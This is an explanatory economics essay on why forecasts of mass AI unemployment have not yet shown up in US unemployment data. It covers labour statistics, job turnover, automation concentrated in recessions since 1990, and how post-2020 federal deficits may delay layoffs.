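# Forecasts of mass unemployment from AI, and why the job losses might be delayed

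## How displacement differs from unemployment

Since 2025 the heads of several artificial intelligence (AI) companies have forecast mass unemployment. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has forecast a rate of 10 to 20 percent. AI systems have become good enough to make such forecasts worth examining. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026), a survey for the Carnegie Endowment, describes a test that OpenAI built from real professional tasks, which take a person seven hours on average. Expert judges rated the answers of GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, as equal to or better than a professional's in 83 percent of cases. Yet the US unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier (J News Network, *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports*, 2026).

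The forecasts differ from the unemployment figure partly because people often use "displacement" and "unemployment" interchangeably. Displacement is an event, the loss of a job because a technology or a change in the business has removed the need for it. It counts as displacement even if the worker finds another job within days. Unemployment is a condition that statisticians measure in one week of each month. Tawil quotes Amodei predicting that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, which is a forecast of displacement. Turning it into an unemployment rate requires an assumption about what those workers do next, and Amodei would "bet pretty strongly against" new jobs making up the whole loss.

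### Who counts as unemployed

The US unemployment rate comes from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households, which the Census Bureau carries out for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Under the definitions in the BLS's monthly release, *The Employment Situation* (2026), anyone aged 16 or over who did any paid work in the survey week, even an hour, is employed. Someone without work is unemployed only if they were available for a job and had actively looked for one in the previous four weeks, though people waiting to be called back from a layoff need not have looked. The unemployment rate is the unemployed as a percentage of the labour force, which is the employed and the unemployed combined. In October 2026 the labour force was 170.7 million people, of whom 7.1 million were unemployed, a rate of 4.1 percent.

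An accountant who loses a salaried post and now drives a delivery van two mornings a week counts as employed. In October, 4.8 million people were working part time because their hours had been cut or they could not find full-time work, 339,000 more than in September. Someone who has given up looking for work is counted as outside the labour force, along with students and the retired. Another 6.0 million people wanted a job in October but did not meet the definition of unemployed, and counting them all as unemployed would raise the unemployment rate to about 7.4 percent.

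The unemployment rate can fall while jobs disappear, because people who stop looking for work are no longer counted as unemployed. In a town of 1,600 adults where 950 work and 50 are looking for work, the labour force is 1,000 and the unemployment rate is 5 percent. An insurance office then replaces ten clerks with software, and all ten start looking for work. In the same month, 20 of the people who were already looking give up. The town now has 940 people in work, 40 unemployed and a labour force of 980, so its unemployment rate has dropped to 4.1 percent, although ten jobs have gone and nobody has found work. The share of all adults who have a job falls from 59.4 to 58.8 percent, which is why economists like to read the two figures together.

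Between June and July 2026, the US household survey recorded 87,000 fewer people in work, yet the unemployment rate edged down from 4.2 to 4.1 percent because the labour force shrank by 264,000. The rate also fell in November despite job losses, because about 178,000 people left the workforce, according to Rainey (2026) in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. These figures are not particular evidence of an AI effect. People also leave the labour force when they retire or emigrate, and monthly movements of this size are well within the survey's margin of error.

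The job count in the headlines comes from a different source, the employer survey. Each month the BLS collects payroll records from about 119,000 businesses and government agencies, which account for roughly 26 percent of nonfarm payroll jobs. This survey counts jobs, while the household survey counts people, so a nurse who works at two hospitals appears twice in the employer survey and once in the household survey. Farm workers, nannies employed by families, and self-employed plumbers with unincorporated businesses appear only in the household survey.

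The employer and household surveys can disagree about the same month. In October 2026 employers reported 165,000 more jobs, while the household survey showed 463,000 more people in work. Chance explains some of the gap, since the BLS regards a monthly change as statistically significant only above about 122,000 in the employer survey and about 650,000 in the household survey. The BLS also revises the employer figures as late replies come in. It first put September's job growth at 29,000 and raised it to 60,000 a month later. J News Network reports that it then cut the figure to 3,000.

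The number of new jobs the country needs each month can change. Dean Baker, a co-founder of the Center for Economic and Policy Research, says in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) that job growth averaged 47,000 a month over the three months to November. With net immigration near zero, he adds, that is by most estimates enough to keep unemployment from rising. Job creation can therefore be weak while the unemployment rate stays low, even if AI has no effect.

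### The arithmetic of job turnover

Displacement raises unemployment only if workers are displaced faster than employers rehire them, and large numbers of people leave and start jobs every month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) reports 5.4 million hires and 5.3 million separations, or departures of all kinds, in September 2026. The separations included 3.4 million quits and 1.6 million layoffs and discharges; the remaining 0.3 million were mostly retirements, deaths and transfers. October's totals were almost the same, with 5.4 million hires and 5.2 million separations, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026).

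Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, finds this turnover reassuring. In an interview for Lichtenberg's *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says* (2026), he estimates that roughly 5 million jobs are created and 4.8 million destroyed each month, and he expects AI to be one more change of that sort. His numbers are close to those for hires and separations, which differ from jobs created and destroyed. When a bookkeeper quits and the firm hires another, the BLS records one separation and one hire, but the number of jobs stays the same. Displacement belongs with the 1.6 million layoffs, or with attrition, in which firms shrink by leaving jobs unfilled after people quit.

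If AI displaces 15 million US workers over ten years, a total Goldman Sachs has put forward, that would average 125,000 a month. This is 2.4 percent of September's separations, or about 8 percent of the layoffs and discharges. Losses of that size could be hard to notice in the monthly data, since the BLS revised its estimate of August's layoffs by 127,000 between one release and the next.

How much unemployment this adds depends on how long each person takes to find work. If everyone needs three months, the people looking at any moment are those who lost their jobs in the past three months, or 375,000. In general, the number of extra unemployed people equals the number displaced each month multiplied by the months each spends searching. In October the median unemployed person had been looking for 11.9 weeks. The mean was higher, at 27.1 weeks, because 2.0 million people had been out of work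 for 27 weeks or longer. Both figures describe searches still in progress, so they are a rough guide to how long a displaced worker would need. The table estimates the extra unemployment for several search times, using 125,000 displaced workers a month and October's labour force.

| Time each displaced worker takes to find a job | Extra people unemployed | Percentage points added to the rate |
|---|---|---|
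| 12 weeks (the October median) | 0.3 million | 0.2 |
| 27 weeks (the October mean) | 0.8 million | 0.5 |
| One year | 1.5 million | 0.9 |
| Two years | 3.0 million | 1.8 |
| Never, and still looking after ten years | 15 million | 8.8 |

Only the bottom row reaches the range of the executives' forecasts, at about 13 percent unemployment, and it requires that no displaced worker find a job in a decade. For the rate to reach 10 percent if displaced workers searched for 27 weeks, there would have to be 10 million more unemployed people. AI would have to displace about 1.6 million workers every month, as many as employers now lay off or discharge in total.

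Spreading the losses evenly over ten years is the mildest assumption, however. If half of the 15 million lost their jobs in a single year, and none found another by the end of it, unemployment would rise by 4.4 points. Faster job losses would also lengthen job searches, because more people would be competing for the same vacancies.

### Spending and the search for work

Tawil gives the simplified example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four automatic checkouts and one attendant. If customers buy no more than before, the shop no longer needs three of the cashiers. Whether they stay unemployed for long depends on hiring elsewhere, and so on aggregate demand, which is total spending on an economy's goods and services by households, firms, government and foreigners.

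Governments influence aggregate demand through fiscal policy, their decisions about spending and taxes. A fiscal expansion is a spending increase or tax cut that adds to aggregate demand. It usually enlarges the deficit, the amount by which the government spends more than it collects. Central banks, such as the Federal Reserve in the United States, set monetary policy. They lower interest rates to encourage borrowing and spending, and raise them to restrain both.

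Job losses caused by weak demand can easily be mistaken for automation. Just under 82 percent of Americans aged 25 to 54 had a job in the spring of 2000. After the financial crisis the share fell below 75 percent, and four years later it had recovered only to 77.1 percent. In 2011 President Barack Obama cited cash machines and airport kiosks as part of the explanation. Yglesias (2025), in *It's time to take AI job loss seriously*, instead blames fiscal and monetary policy that did too little to revive spending. The later recovery supports his view. The share rose to 80.6 percent by January 2020 and, after falling during the pandemic, returned to 80.9 percent by June 2023, although cash machines were still in use. Yglesias tells this story to show that he has been sceptical about automation, however, and then argues that AI should now be treated differently.

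### Exposure, and three answers to the puzzle

Estimates of how many jobs AI might displace usually begin with exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Researchers at OpenAI, the Wharton business school and the Centre for the Governance of AI estimated that GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old, could speed up more than half the tasks of over 46 percent of workers once developers had built suitable software around it. Tawil treats such numbers as an upper bound on automation. They measure potential. A firm whose lawyers draft contracts in half the time may take on more clients or hire fewer juniors, and exposure is the same in both cases.

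Earlier automation had the greatest effect on routine jobs, such as clerical work and machine operation, which consist mostly of tasks that follow set rules. Exposure to AI extends well beyond these jobs into professional work. So far, unemployment among professionals is low. In October it was 2.1 percent in management, professional and related occupations, compared with 5.5 percent in service occupations.

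One explanation for the puzzle is that the losses are delayed. A firm must reorganise its staffing and methods before software can replace workers, which is disruptive, and it has little reason to do so while sales and profits are high. They are high now, with the economy growing at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, helped by investment in AI, according to ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026). On this view, layoffs stay low until a recession, when many firms cut jobs at once and do not rehire. If so, the worrying case in the arithmetic above, in which millions are displaced in a single year, is the realistic one.

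Others think job losses on the forecast scale will not happen. Some expect AI to take decades to spread because it is unreliable and firms are hard to redesign; others expect it to create more work than it removes. They can cite *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026), which reports that vacancies in October rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, fields that look especially vulnerable to AI. The hiring rate, however, did not change. Tabarrok adds that when less work is needed, hours can fall instead of jobs. He calculates that annual hours per worker in the United States have fallen from nearly 3,000 in 1870 to about 1,800 without a matching rise in unemployment. Recent data do not yet show hours falling in this way, since the average working week was 34.4 hours in October 2026 and 34.2 a year before. Michael Manos,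 chief technology officer of the data company Dun & Bradstreet, told Lichtenberg that when AI cut an eight-hour job to two hours, the time saved went into more work.

The remaining explanation is that the losses have begun but are not visible in the overall unemployment rate. Tawil cites Stanford researchers who found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16 percent relative to other workers since late 2022, though other economists dispute this result. Such a decline could easily fail to show up in the rate. A graduate whom no firm hires has not been displaced, because they never held the job, and is not counted as unemployed after returning to university or taking shifts in a bar. Layoffs can meanwhile stay near historic lows, as they have, at 1 percent of employment a month. Testing this explanation requires looking at hiring, and at particular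 occupations and age groups, where a few hundred thousand missing jobs would be noticeable.

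## 1980 to 2020: why automation cut jobs mainly in recessions

People who expect AI's job losses to be delayed can point to a precedent. From the 1980s on, computers and industrial machinery took over much of the work of offices and factories, and routine jobs became much scarcer in the United States. Most of the decline came in three bursts, around the recessions of 1991, 2001 and 2009, and the lost jobs did not return when the economy recovered.

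### Routine jobs disappeared in steps

The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu documented the pattern in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2012, last revised 2018), which connected two changes in the US labour market. One was job polarisation, the shift of employment away from middle-paid occupations and towards the best-paid and worst-paid ones. The other was the jobless recovery, in which output grows again after a recession but employment does not.

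Jaimovich and Siu used monthly data from the government's household survey, from July 1967 to December 2017, and sorted occupations by whether the work is mental or physical and whether it follows set procedures. Secretaries, bank tellers and travel agents do routine mental work, while machine operators and assemblers do routine manual work. Managers and programmers do non-routine mental work, and janitors and care workers do non-routine manual work. Routine jobs, which tend to pay middling wages, fell from about 56 percent of employment in 1982 to 42 percent in 2017. Jaimovich and Siu then divided the number of people in each group by the adult population, so that population growth would not hide a decline.

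Until the late 1980s, routine jobs were a falling share of all jobs because other kinds of work were growing faster, while the number of routine jobs per adult was roughly constant. Between 1990 and 2017 the number per adult fell by about a quarter. It dropped 3.5 percent by the low point of the 1991 recession and another 1.8 percent in the recovery, and was then nearly flat until 2001. It dropped 6.2 percent in the two years around the 2001 low point, levelled off, and dropped 11.3 percent in the two years around the 2009 low point. Jaimovich and Siu calculated that 88 percent of the decline occurred between six months before the start of a recession and six months after its end, though these windows cover only about a fifth of the period.

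Routine workers had always suffered most in recessions, but Jaimovich and Siu's figures for the six recessions show that the aftermath changed. They measured employment per adult and named each recession after the year it ended.

| Recession | Routine jobs as a share of all jobs lost | Months after the trough until employment stopped falling | Months after the trough until employment was back at its trough level |
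|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 97% | 6 | 16 |
| 1975 | 97% | 4 | 10 |
| 1982 | 145% | 2 | 4 |
| 1991 | 89% | 17 | 31 |
| 2001 | 91% | 23 | 55 |
| 2009 | 94% | 23 | 76 |

The share for 1982 exceeds 100 percent because non-routine employment grew during that recession. Output began to recover at the trough in all six cases.

To estimate the effect of routine job losses, Jaimovich and Siu recalculated the last three recoveries as if routine employment had followed its average path in the three before them, leaving all other employment unchanged. Total employment would then have started rising five months after the troughs of 1991 and 2001 and seven months after that of 2009. To check whether the loss of factory jobs explained this result, they repeated the calculation for manufacturing alone, and the recoveries remained jobless. Manufacturing accounted for only 37 percent of the routine jobs lost.

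Jaimovich and Siu's analysis is an accounting exercise, and the survey it uses does not record which technology a firm bought. The link to automation comes from earlier research showing that computers replace workers in tasks with set procedures. Moving work to cheaper countries has a similar effect on the same jobs, and Jaimovich and Siu do not separate the two effects.

### Job advertisements after the 2008 recession

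*Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (Hershbein and Kahn, 2016) gives more direct evidence that firms changed how they worked. It uses the text of nearly 100 million online job advertisements from 2007 and from 2010 to 2015 to test whether employers in places that the recession hit harder began to look for different workers.

Hershbein and Kahn compared 381 metropolitan areas. They used each area's mix of industries in 2004 and 2005, and how those industries fared nationwide, to predict how badly the area would suffer. They did not use actual job losses because a sudden local shift towards skilled workers could itself raise unemployment. Between 2007 and 2010, the share of advertisements with an education requirement rose by 5.4 percentage points more in an area near the severe end of the range, such as Detroit, than in one near the mild end, such as Pittsburgh.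 The share asking for experience rose by 5.0 points more, and the shares asking for computer skills and for analytical skills each rose by about 2 points more.

By 2015, unemployment in hard-hit areas had converged again with unemployment in less affected areas, but job advertisements in the hard-hit areas still asked for more education and experience. About three-quarters of the extra education requirement and 85 percent of the extra experience requirement remained. The higher requirements persisted at the same firms, which on average kept 60 to 70 percent of their 2007 to 2010 increase until 2015. Firms in hard-hit areas also bought more personal computers per worker, although purchases had followed similar trends in both kinds of area before the recession. Requirements rose most at the firms that invested the most.

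Routine manual and routine office work fared differently. In 2009 the recession raised the risk of layoff more in hard-hit areas than in mild ones. The difference was 0.8 percentage points for most workers and 2.3 points for those in routine manual jobs. Routine manual jobs' share of local employment also fell by about 2 points more in hard-hit areas, and only half of that gap had closed by 2015. Clerical, administrative and sales jobs did not decline more in hard-hit areas than in mild ones, but employers required more of the people who did them and paid them slightly more. Nationally, routine office jobs did decline in recessions, according to Jaimovich and Siu, so both groups were shrinking. But AI mostly affects office work, and Hershbein and Kahn's evidence suggests that a recession may change such jobs more than it removes them.

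There is a rival reading, in which employers become pickier when many people are looking for work. Alicia Sasser Modestino, Daniel Shoag and Joshua Ballance, using a version of the same data, found that requirements rose in hard-hit counties and then eased as the labour market improved, and they concluded that firms were merely taking advantage of the slack. Hershbein and Kahn answer that this conclusion depends on a dip in 2012 that later years reversed. Pickiness would not explain the spending on computers either. I find the reply mostly convincing

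In 2015, less-educated people in hard-hit areas were still about one percentage point less likely to have a job, so those labour markets had not fully recovered.

The share of job advertisements with an education requirement rose by 23 percentage points across all areas, from 34 to 57 percent. The comparison between places explains differences of only about 5 points. The rest might reflect the national recession, a longer trend or changes in who advertises online, and the method cannot separate these. It also cannot show how many jobs a recession destroys permanently. By 2014 the gap in computer investment had begun to narrow, which Hershbein and Kahn think may mean that firms in mild areas were catching up. If so, the recession affected the timing of the investment more than the amount.

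### The travel agents

Travel agents are a common example because the technology that replaced them is easy to identify. Customers could book flights online in the late 1990s, but employment at travel agencies fell rapidly only during and after the 2001 recession. Conor Sen makes this point in a Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026), crediting Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe. Sen concludes that workers worried about AI should fear the bust more than the boom.

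Official figures support the timing. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity growth in travel agencies* (2004), hours worked in the industry grew by 0.1 percent a year from 1995 to 2000, then fell 7.0 percent in 2001 and 13.2 percent in 2002, a total drop of 19 percent. In the *Employed full time* series from FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database, the number of women working full time as travel agents fell from 79,000 in 2000 to 50,000 in 2003, but the series is noisy and went from 39,000 in 2006 to 60,000 in 2007. The number of reservation and ticket agents, a larger occupation that FRED also tracks, fell from 174,000 in 2000 to 142,000 in 2003.

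The cause of these cuts is less clear than their timing. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001 people flew less, and the agencies' output fell by 13.1 percent that year. They cut hours by only about half as much, which looks like labour hoarding (keeping staff who are not currently needed because dismissing and rehiring them would cost more). In 2002 output was almost unchanged, but the agencies cut hours by another 13.2 percent. Over the two years, lower output accounts for roughly two-thirds of the fall in hours, and higher output per hour accounts for the rest. That split is uncertain because some of the lost output was probably business that customers had taken to airlines' own websites.

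Travel agency payrolls are now about half their level in 2000, according to Tedeschi's figures, which the venture capital firm a16z quotes in *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*. Over the same period, average weekly pay at the agencies rose from 87 to 99 percent of the average for all workers. The firm, which invests in AI companies, finds the case reassuring because the share of Americans in work, adjusted for age, is about the same as in 2000. That is a fair point about unemployment over 25 years, but it shows little about how the agents who lost their jobs in 2002 fared in 2003.

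### Why firms wait for a slump

Economists have proposed several reasons why a firm might delay adopting a technology that saves money. Most involve the disruption that reorganisation causes.

The simplest explanation is that firms lose fewer sales by introducing new systems in a recession, when the staff learning them have fewer customers to serve. Kathryn Koenders and Richard Rogerson argued in 2005 that managers concentrate on growth in good times, letting inefficiencies build up, and turn to cutting costs in bad times. David Berger's 2012 paper emphasised how the costs and benefits of layoffs to a firm change over the business cycle. In a 2018 model by Alexandr Kopytov, Nikolai Roussanov and Mathieu Taschereau-Dumouchel, firms reorganise and workers retrain in downturns because both give up less income by doing so then.

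Sales lost while reorganising can justify a short delay in automating, but not necessarily a long one. Suppose a new technology would save a firm 20 million dollars a year, and reorganising to use it would cost 35 million in lost profit during a boom but only 10 million in a slump. If a slump is one year away, waiting saves the firm 25 million on the reorganisation but forgoes 20 million of savings from the technology, leaving it 5 million better off. If the slump is two years away, waiting forgoes 40 million of those savings and leaves the firm 15 million worse off.

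The longest wait that pays is the difference between the two costs of reorganising, divided by the annual saving. Here that is 25 divided by 20, or one year and three months. Because the firm does not know when the slump will come, with these numbers it should wait another year only if it thinks the chance of a slump within that year is above 80 percent.

That is a serious limitation, because booms last much longer than 15 months. The US economy grew for ten years before the 2001 recession and for six years before the next one. Lost sales alone can explain why firms would put off a reorganisation when they expect a recession soon, but not why they would wait for most of a decade.

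Firms can delay longer if the technology saves them little. If the firm in the example saved 2 million dollars a year instead of 20 million, it could profitably wait up to twelve and a half years. If it saved 50 million a year, it would wait no more than six months. Firms with the least to gain should therefore wait longest, and a technology that improves quickly, as AI does, should shorten the wait.

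A firm may also delay because it does not know how to reorganise. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, describe how electricity let factories spread their machines along a production line instead of clustering them around a heavy central driveshaft, as steam power had required. Owners first had to redesign their factories, and by the early 1920s, four decades after Edison's light bulb, only half of US factory capacity ran on electricity. Koenders and Rogerson's explanation also works if managers make no calculation and simply neglect costs while profits are good. The delay then lasts as long as the boom, which government deficits can prolong. The banks that forecast AI layoffs in the next recession rely on a similar argument.

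Recessions can also hinder automation, because a firm short of cash may be unable to pay for new equipment, and business investment generally falls. But Hershbein and Kahn found that investment in computers held up better in hard-hit areas than in mildly affected ones, which suggests that the incentive to reorganise can outweigh the shortage of money.

### How growth and attrition hide a surplus

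Even a firm that reorganises during a boom may not need to dismiss anyone. Suppose new software allows 800 people to do the work of 1,000. If sales grow by 5 percent a year, the firm will need all 1,000 again in about four and a half years. If sales are flat but 10 percent of workers leave each year and are not replaced, the workforce will fall to 800 in a little over two years. With both growth and attrition, the surplus will disappear in less than a year and a half.

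A firm that relies on attrition lays nobody off, but it stops replacing the people who leave. A firm of 1,000 with 10 percent annual turnover would normally hire 100 people a year to stay the same size. Hershbein and Kahn cite an estimate that about two-thirds of all hiring replaces people who have left. When a firm stops this hiring, the effect falls on people who are looking for work, including those who have just left school or university.

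In a recession, sales fall and fewer workers quit, so firms are more likely to cut jobs through layoffs. Suppose a firm has 1,000 workers but needs only 800 with new methods. If sales fall by 10 percent, it needs only 720. Few other employers are hiring, so its staff are less likely to leave. If only 5 percent leave each year, attrition would take more than six years to remove the surplus, so the firm lays off 280 people. When sales return to their old level, it needs 800 workers and rehires only 80. When many firms do this, the result is a jobless recovery, in which output recovers but most of the lost jobs do not return.

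The stepped pattern can therefore appear even if firms adopt the technology steadily instead of waiting for a recession. Growing sales can keep employment level until a recession reduces sales and firms cut the workers they no longer need. The travel agencies look more like this case. Their output per hour rose by 2.9 percent a year from 1995 to 2000, when output was growing and hours were flat, and only slightly faster, by about 3.5 percent a year, from 2000 to 2002. Much of the change in working methods had therefore taken place during the boom.

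Both accounts predict that layoffs come late, but they differ on output per worker before a recession. If firms wait for a recession to automate, output per worker should improve little until the slump and then jump. If firms automate during the boom and growth hides the effect on jobs, output per worker should already be rising while payrolls stay flat.

### Objections and replies

Jaimovich and Siu's central result rests on only three recessions, so they tried to enlarge the sample by looking at individual US states. In the median state that went through the 1982 recession, employment gains over the next two years equaled 156 percent of the jobs lost. After 2009, employment in most states was still falling two years later. If routine jobs had recovered as they did after 1982, the median state would have regained 128 percent of its losses. This helps to show that the pattern was widespread,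 but the states are not 35 independent tests, because they shared the same national recession, central bank and federal budget.

Weak demand may explain the slow recoveries without technology playing a part, as Yglesias argues about the years after 2009. Jordi Galí, Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters reached a similar view in 2012, finding that output and employment had both recovered slowly and that the relation between them had not changed. Jaimovich and Siu reply that growth in a recovery should be measured against the preceding loss, and that by this measure output has rebounded about as strongly since 1990 as before, while employment has not. Their reply is weaker for a shallow recession such as that of 2001, because an economy that has lost little output can regain it with very little growth. Hershbein and Kahn have a better answer, because they compare places within one country under the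 same national policies. However, their evidence is about the kind of worker firms wanted, not the total number of jobs.

This explanation is harder to support in other rich countries. Jaimovich and Siu examined 14 Western European countries and found that recoveries there had become jobless too. Before 1990, employment gains in the first year after a recession averaged 1.4 times the jobs lost in the recession. Since then, employment has kept falling in that year, by an average of about 0.7 times the loss. But they had no comparable occupational data to link this change to routine jobs. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels looked for the link across industries in a 2017 study that Jaimovich and Siu discuss. They found that industries that relied heavily on routine work recovered jobs more slowly after recessions in the United States, but found no statistically significant slowdown in the other rich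 countries.

One reply is that comparing industries is too coarse, because most of the shift away from routine work happens within them, as when an insurer employs fewer clerks and more analysts. Paul Gaggl and Sylvia Kaufmann sorted workers in 16 countries by skill level and did find that employment recovered more slowly once polarisation had begun, though the change was smaller than in the United States. Jaimovich and Siu themselves say that the international link needs further study. If automation alone produced the American pattern, the same pattern should have appeared wherever firms bought the same computers, so something particular to the United States probably contributed. One possible factor is that American employers can dismiss staff more easily than most European employers can.

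Over a longer period, technological change looks gradual. Deming and colleagues traced US occupations back to 1880 and found that farming's share of employment fell by about 4 percentage points a decade until 1970, and that blue-collar work's share later declined at a similar pace. Their early figures come from censuses ten years apart, so they cannot show whether the losses within a decade came smoothly or in a burst. The mix of occupations was more stable from 1990 to 2017, the period of the jobless recoveries, than at any other time since 1880. The bursts of job loss that Jaimovich and Siu identified were sharp for the workers concerned, but the overall change was modest by historical standards.

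Some job losses also happened outside recessions. Deming and colleagues report that the United States had 850,000 fewer retail sales workers in 2023 than in 2013, a fall of 25 percent, while the economy added more than 19 million jobs. They attribute the decline largely to online shopping. The decline began well before the 2020 pandemic recession, in the middle of a long expansion.

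## 2020 to 2026: how government deficits weaken the incentive to cut staff

When sales keep growing, a firm can put off the reorganisation that would let AI replace its staff. Government deficits help sales grow, and the US federal government has run unusually large ones since the pandemic recession of 2020. These deficits may be part of the reason AI has eliminated so few jobs. Economists have good evidence that deficits raise spending, but it is much less certain whether they also change what managers do with AI.

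### From a tax cut to a postponed layoff

Every dollar of a government's deficit becomes income for somebody. Suppose Congress cuts a family's taxes by $2,000 and the family puts the money toward a new boiler. A heating company gains a sale while its rent and office salaries stay the same, so much of the extra revenue becomes profit. The company's staff and suppliers then spend part of what they earn, which raises sales at other firms.

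Suppose the heating company employs 50 technicians, each of whom costs 100,000 dollars a year and brings in 150,000 after the cost of parts. It buys AI software that plans routes and diagnoses faults, so that 45 technicians can do the work of 50. If customers are waiting, the company earns more by keeping everyone. The 50 technicians can now do the work of 55 or 56, which brings in about 830,000 dollars more a year without raising the wage bill. Dismissing five people would save only 500,000. If no customers are waiting, the spare capacity earns nothing, and dismissals become the obvious way to profit from the software. Deficits affect the choice by lengthening waiting lists across the economy.

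Low unemployment gives the company another reason to keep people it does not need this month. If it dismisses five technicians and wants them back a year later, they will probably have other jobs, and it will have to recruit and train replacements. Many US employers dismissed staff in the spring of 2020 and struggled to rehire when spending recovered the next year. Some responded by hoarding labour. Pringle (2025), in *Forget the 'low-hire, low-fire' jobs market*, recalls technology companies keeping skilled people so that rivals could not hire them.

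A manager who wants a smaller workforce can rely on attrition, and the owners may not press for faster cuts while profits are good.

Deficits could therefore hold unemployment down by creating jobs for workers whom AI has displaced, or by keeping firms from dismissing workers. Economists have standard methods for estimating job creation, but postponed dismissals depend on how managers behave and are much harder to count.

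### The profits identity

The claim that deficits raise profits has a basis in accounting that the Polish economist Michał Kalecki worked out in the 1930s and 1940s. Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, is the same whether statisticians add up the spending on it or the income from it.

On the spending side, GDP = Cw + Cp + I + G + NX, where Cw is what workers spend, Cp is what the owners of firms spend out of profits, I is investment, G is government purchases, and NX is net exports (exports minus imports).

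On the income side, GDP = W + P + T, where W is wages after tax, including benefits, P is profits after tax, and T is the tax the government collects minus the benefits it pays.

Setting the two sides equal and solving for profits gives the profits identity:

P = I + (G − T) + Cp + NX − (W − Cw)

The term G − T is the government deficit, and W − Cw is workers' saving. Total profits therefore equal investment plus the government deficit, net exports and spending out of profits, minus workers' saving. This version leaves out income from abroad and counts profits before depreciation.

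In an example economy with a GDP of 100, workers spend 57, owners spend 8, firms invest 18, the government buys 22, and net exports are −5. The government collects 16 in tax after paying benefits, and workers take home 60, of which they save 3. Profits are the remaining 24 (100 − 16 − 60). The identity also gives 24, by adding investment (18), the government deficit (22 − 16 = 6), owners' spending (8) and net exports (−5), then subtracting workers' saving (3).

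If the government cuts workers' taxes by 1 and they spend the money on domestically made goods, profits rise from 24 to 25, provided nothing else changes. If they save it, the extra saving cancels the larger deficit and profits stay at 24. Profits also stay at 24 if workers spend the money on imports, because net exports fall by 1. If the extra borrowing pushes up interest rates and firms invest less, profits may not rise.

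The identity is an accounting relationship, so it does not prove that deficits cause profits. It holds in every economy at all times, whatever causes profits or deficits to change. In a slump, profits fall first, and tax receipts fall with them, enlarging the deficit. Someone looking only at the totals for those years might conclude that deficits reduce profits.

The identity also includes investment, which the AI boom has raised. When a cloud computing company buys chips, the seller records the revenue at once, while the buyer spreads the cost over several years, so total profits rise at first. The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a left-leaning research group, estimates in *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S* that the kinds of investment associated with AI added 0.76 percentage points to growth in the first half of 2025, against 0.4 points in an average year from 2007 to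 2019. EPI attributes only the excess of about 0.35 points to AI, and notes that imports may make up a third or more of the equipment. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), L. Randall Wray, an economist at the Levy Economics Institute, gives a much higher estimate, attributing 40 percent of growth in the same half-year to the AI boom. On either estimate, both deficits and AI investment are supporting sales.

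Profits have not closely followed the deficit in recent years. EPI finds that the share of non-financial corporate income going to profits rose by about 5 percentage points between the end of 2019 and the end of 2023. Workers won back 2 of those points during 2024 and 2025, although deficits remained large. *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), projected that total corporate profits would fall from 11.3 percent of GDP in 2025 to 10.8 percent in 2027, while the deficit would barely change.

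### The deficits of 2020 to 2026

The US federal deficit was 1.99 trillion dollars in the budget year from October 2025 to September 2026, according to Treasury figures reported in *US annual budget gap hits nearly $2 trillion, largest in 5 years* (Burns, 2026).

| Budget year | Federal deficit, percent of GDP |
|---|---|
| 2020 | about 15 |
| 2021 | about 12 |
| 2022 | about 5 |
| 2023 | about 6 |
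| 2024 | 6.3 |
| 2025 | 5.8 |
| 2026 | 6.2 |

The federal deficit averaged 3.8 percent of GDP over the 50 years to 2025. CBO put the 2025 deficit at 5.9 percent in its *Monthly Budget Review* (2025) and counted only eight larger deficits since 1946. Six of the eight came during or soon after the financial crisis or the pandemic. The deficits of 2023 to 2026 are unusual because unemployment was low.

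The pandemic deficits paid for relief spending and temporary tax cuts, and federal debt rose from 79 percent of GDP at the end of 2019 to about 100 percent a year later, according to the U.S. Treasury's *An Unsustainable Fiscal Path*. Households saved much of the money at first, since shops and restaurants were closed, and spent more of it from 2021. The identity suggests that profits should rise as households spend their savings, and profits did rise. But EPI attributes the rise to strained supply chains, which gave firms the power to raise prices, and the identity is equally consistent with that explanation.

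Employment also recovered much faster than after the three previous recessions. This is probably the best evidence for the view that generous deficits prevent jobless recoveries. But the comparison is awkward because many people laid off in 2020 still had jobs to return to when their employers reopened.

The next large fiscal expansion was the tax law President Donald Trump signed on 4 July 2025, which its supporters call the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. CBO expected the law to make GDP 0.9 percent higher in 2026 than it would otherwise have been and to add 4.7 trillion dollars to federal debt by 2035, according to *OBBBA Dynamic Score Comes In at $4.7 Trillion*, a summary by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), which campaigns for smaller deficits. New tariffs were expected to recover about 3 trillion dollars of that, but the Supreme Court struck down many of them in 2026,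 and the Treasury refunded 145 billion dollars within the budget year.

The 0.9 percent overstates how much the law raised spending from one year to the next. CBO measured it against a baseline in which the 2017 tax cuts expired, and most of the new law extended them. A family whose tax rate stayed the same in 2026 had no more to spend than in 2025, but CBO counted it as having avoided a tax increase.

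Some of the deficit also does little to raise sales. CRFB's *U.S. Ran a $2 Trillion Deficit Last Year, We Estimate* (2026) estimates that federal interest costs rose by 125 billion dollars in the 2026 budget year, more than half of the increase in the deficit. Interest goes to bondholders, who tend to save more of their income than other people, and some of whom live abroad. Tariff refunds gave importers money but no new customers, so they created no new work for idle staff.

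### What forecasters expected in 2026

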